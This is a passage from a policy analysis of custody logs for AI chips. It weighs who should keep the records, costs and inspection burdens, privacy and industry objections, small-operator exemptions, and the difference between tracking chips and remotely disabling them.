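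The draft treaty on superintelligence depends on fuller registration. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites. This threshold is about one-fiftieth of that in the American remote-access rule. Two ordinary eight-GPU H100 servers would be right at the limit, so inspectors would have to deal with universities and small companies as well as the largest data centres. But a hidden cluster of almost any useful size would be illegal, and inspectors who found one would not have to prove what it was for.

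Al Ramiah and colleagues would also combine their registry with limits on production and technical limits inside the chips. Their plan needs every major chip-making country to cooperate, because chips from a country that refused would never enter the registry. Sampling has the same weakness, since a factory outside the agreement contributes no records to sample.

### Four possible keepers

A custody log needs a keeper to run it, accept entries and store them. Witnesses can stop the keeper from secretly rewriting old entries, but the keeper still decides whether to accept new ones and often sees more of the contents than anyone else.

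| Keeper | Access to data | Conflict of interest | Cost | Acceptability to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Excellent at the factory, weaker after each resale | It earns money from the buyers it would have to report | Low, because it already runs attestation services | Poor |
| National regulator | Good where it can compel companies to report | It may protect its own country's companies or allies | Moderate, mainly for inspectors | Poor |
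| International body | Whatever its members agree to give it | Members may put pressure on its staff | High | Good, if rivals share control |
| Operators who check one another | Excellent at their own sites, limited elsewhere | They compete, but all gain from lenient checks | Moderate, with some duplicated work | Fair, if rivals' operators take part |

The chip maker has to be involved because only it can issue device certificates, but it should not be the only one keeping the records. In the Megaspeed dispute, outsiders could not confirm Nvidia's account because the company did not give them a full count. A maker's log would also cover only its own products, so a data centre with chips from three companies would appear in three logs.

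A regulator can penalise people for false entries, which the other three mostly cannot do, but its policies can change. BIS created the Data Center Validated End User programme in October 2024, rewrote its rules three months later, announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rewritten rules, and abolished the programme in November 2026. A GPU that a company bought when the programme began could easily still be in use. A custody log has to last longer than the programme did, so the rules should say who takes the log over if a government stops maintaining it.

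A regulator would spend far more on staff than on computers. At the pace assumed earlier, checking 295 servers takes about 100 person-hours. Doing this four times a year at each of 100 sites would take about 40,000 hours, the work of about 22 full-time inspectors, not counting time for travel, reports or investigations.

Of the four possible keepers, only an international body is one that two hostile states could both accept. The IAEA shows that such a body can collect records and inspect sites for decades, but its inspectors can work only where states let them in, and North Korea expelled them. A new body would need a treaty, a budget and trained staff before it made its first check, so it can't help with smuggling in 2027.

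Operators could act as witnesses for one another, countersigning only the roots of each other's logs. This takes little effort and reveals nothing about the logs' contents. They could also inspect each other's data centres, but few companies would let a competitor in. Shared interests are a problem in both cases. A few cloud companies acting as witnesses could collude with a log's keeper, and all of them might prefer checks that are easy to pass. At least some witnesses should therefore come from outside the industry.

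In the most practical arrangement for export control, the chip maker would enrol each chip, the regulator would keep the log, and outside witnesses would sign its roots. The maker then could not remove an awkward customer from the record, and officials could not do so secretly. Two rival states could each keep a log of the chips in their own territory and witness the other's. They would not need to agree on a single keeper, but they would still need inspections to check that the entries were true. A permanent international body makes more sense once many states have joined, because otherwise every pair of states would have to arrange its own inspections.

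### Lost sales, surveillance and small operators

Chip companies fear that buyers will not want hardware that reports on them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, opposes the Chip Security Act's on-chip mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026). It warns that complex and unproven features could undermine trust in American chips worldwide.

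This objection matters to supporters of custody logs as well as to shareholders, because an American mandate covers only chips that American law can reach. If a company in the Gulf or Southeast Asia bought Chinese chips instead, the United States would lose the sale and the verifier could no longer track that company's computing power. If a tracking rule drove away enough buyers, the log would cover a shrinking share of the world's chips, even if its records remained very accurate.

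Supporters have good evidence that such measures are feasible. Location checks have already worked on H100s and, by the estimates given earlier, would be cheap to run. Nvidia itself has decided to require monitoring software at neoclouds abroad. The SIA statement also concerns mechanisms on the chip, whereas a log of signed transfers needs no change to the chip. It is harder to tell whether buyers would leave. SIA gives no estimate of lost sales, but the effect of Nvidia's new requirement on its orders could provide some of the first evidence.

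Privacy is another concern. The 2024 rule for validated end users called for a list of each data centre's customers and their activities, and the remote-access rule calls for information on who owns those customers. A government that combined these records with a log of every GPU would know in detail which companies were training AI, where, and on how much hardware. It could use that information to help its own companies or choose targets for espionage.

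A custody log does not have to record customers or workloads, and cryptographic commitments can hide most of what it does record until an inspector has a reason to look. These techniques protect operators better from competitors and foreign states than from a domestic regulator, which can usually order a company to reveal the hidden data. For protection from the regulator, operators would need legal limits on what information it may request, how long it may keep that information and with whom it may share it.

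Inspection is harder on small operators because the number of servers to check does not shrink in proportion to the site. At a company with 25 eight-GPU servers, inspectors would have to check 24 to have a 95% chance of finding one missing server. At a site with 12,500 servers, checking 295 would give them the same chance of detecting a 1% loss. The small company would therefore undergo about 40 times as many server checks per GPU. It is also less likely to have staff who can manage signing keys.

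Smugglers would take advantage of an exemption for small operators. If the threshold were 750 GPUs, 20 shell companies could buy 700 each and collect 14,000 without keeping any records. It would be better to lighten small operators' duties than to remove them. Every buyer could sign for purchases and resales, perhaps through a free service run by the chip maker, while inspectors mainly visited large sites and suspicious buyers. BIS could check the others by directed video or the random return requests described earlier. Sending away one GPU would affect a company with 200 more than a company with 100,000, so the loan of a replacement chip would matter most to small firms.

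### Recording a chip and disabling it

Objections to tracking are often about switching the hardware off, which a log cannot do. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches.

A Chinese buyer has reason to worry even if the denial is true. Location checks and attestation depend on firmware that an American company writes and signs, and the buyer cannot fully inspect it. If the United States can order Nvidia to add a feature that reports a chip's location, it might later order an update that stops the chip from working. American buyers would have the same worry about hardware from a Chinese company.

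Mistakes and attacks could also do more harm with an automatic shutdown mechanism than with a log. If a clerk enters the wrong serial number in a log, the operator adds a correction. If the same mistake triggered a shutdown, it could halt a training run on thousands of GPUs or interrupt a hospital's computer systems. An attacker who broke into a log might read or delay its entries, but one who gained control of a shutdown mechanism could hold a country's data centres to ransom.

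Some proposals combine record-keeping with controls that can limit or disable chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues' technical limits include caps on computation and licences that a chip would need to keep running. The flexHEG enclosure could also disable a chip after a break-in. Supporters point out that recording alone cannot restrain a state that openly leaves an agreement, so a treaty whose members fear a sudden exit might need more than a log. An export regulator trying to find out where 500 servers went could do so with signed records, and adding a shutdown mechanism would make the job much harder politically.

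The parties can also design the log so that no one can use it to control the chip. Recording transfers, seal readings and photographs requires no connection to the GPU. An inspector on site can collect attestations without a network connection. For remote checks, the operator can run read-only software with public source code, such as the Fleet Intelligence agent. Joining the log would then give no one a new backdoor, although any backdoor already in the chip would remain.

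Certificate revocation falls between recording and disabling. A GPU with a revoked certificate still runs, but it fails every attestation, so customers who insist on attested hardware will refuse to rent it. A chip maker or government that could revoke certificates at will could make a competitor's data centre much less valuable without touching its machines. The rules for the log should therefore list the grounds for revocation, such as confirmation that a key has been copied, and give the owner time to appeal before a revocation takes effect.
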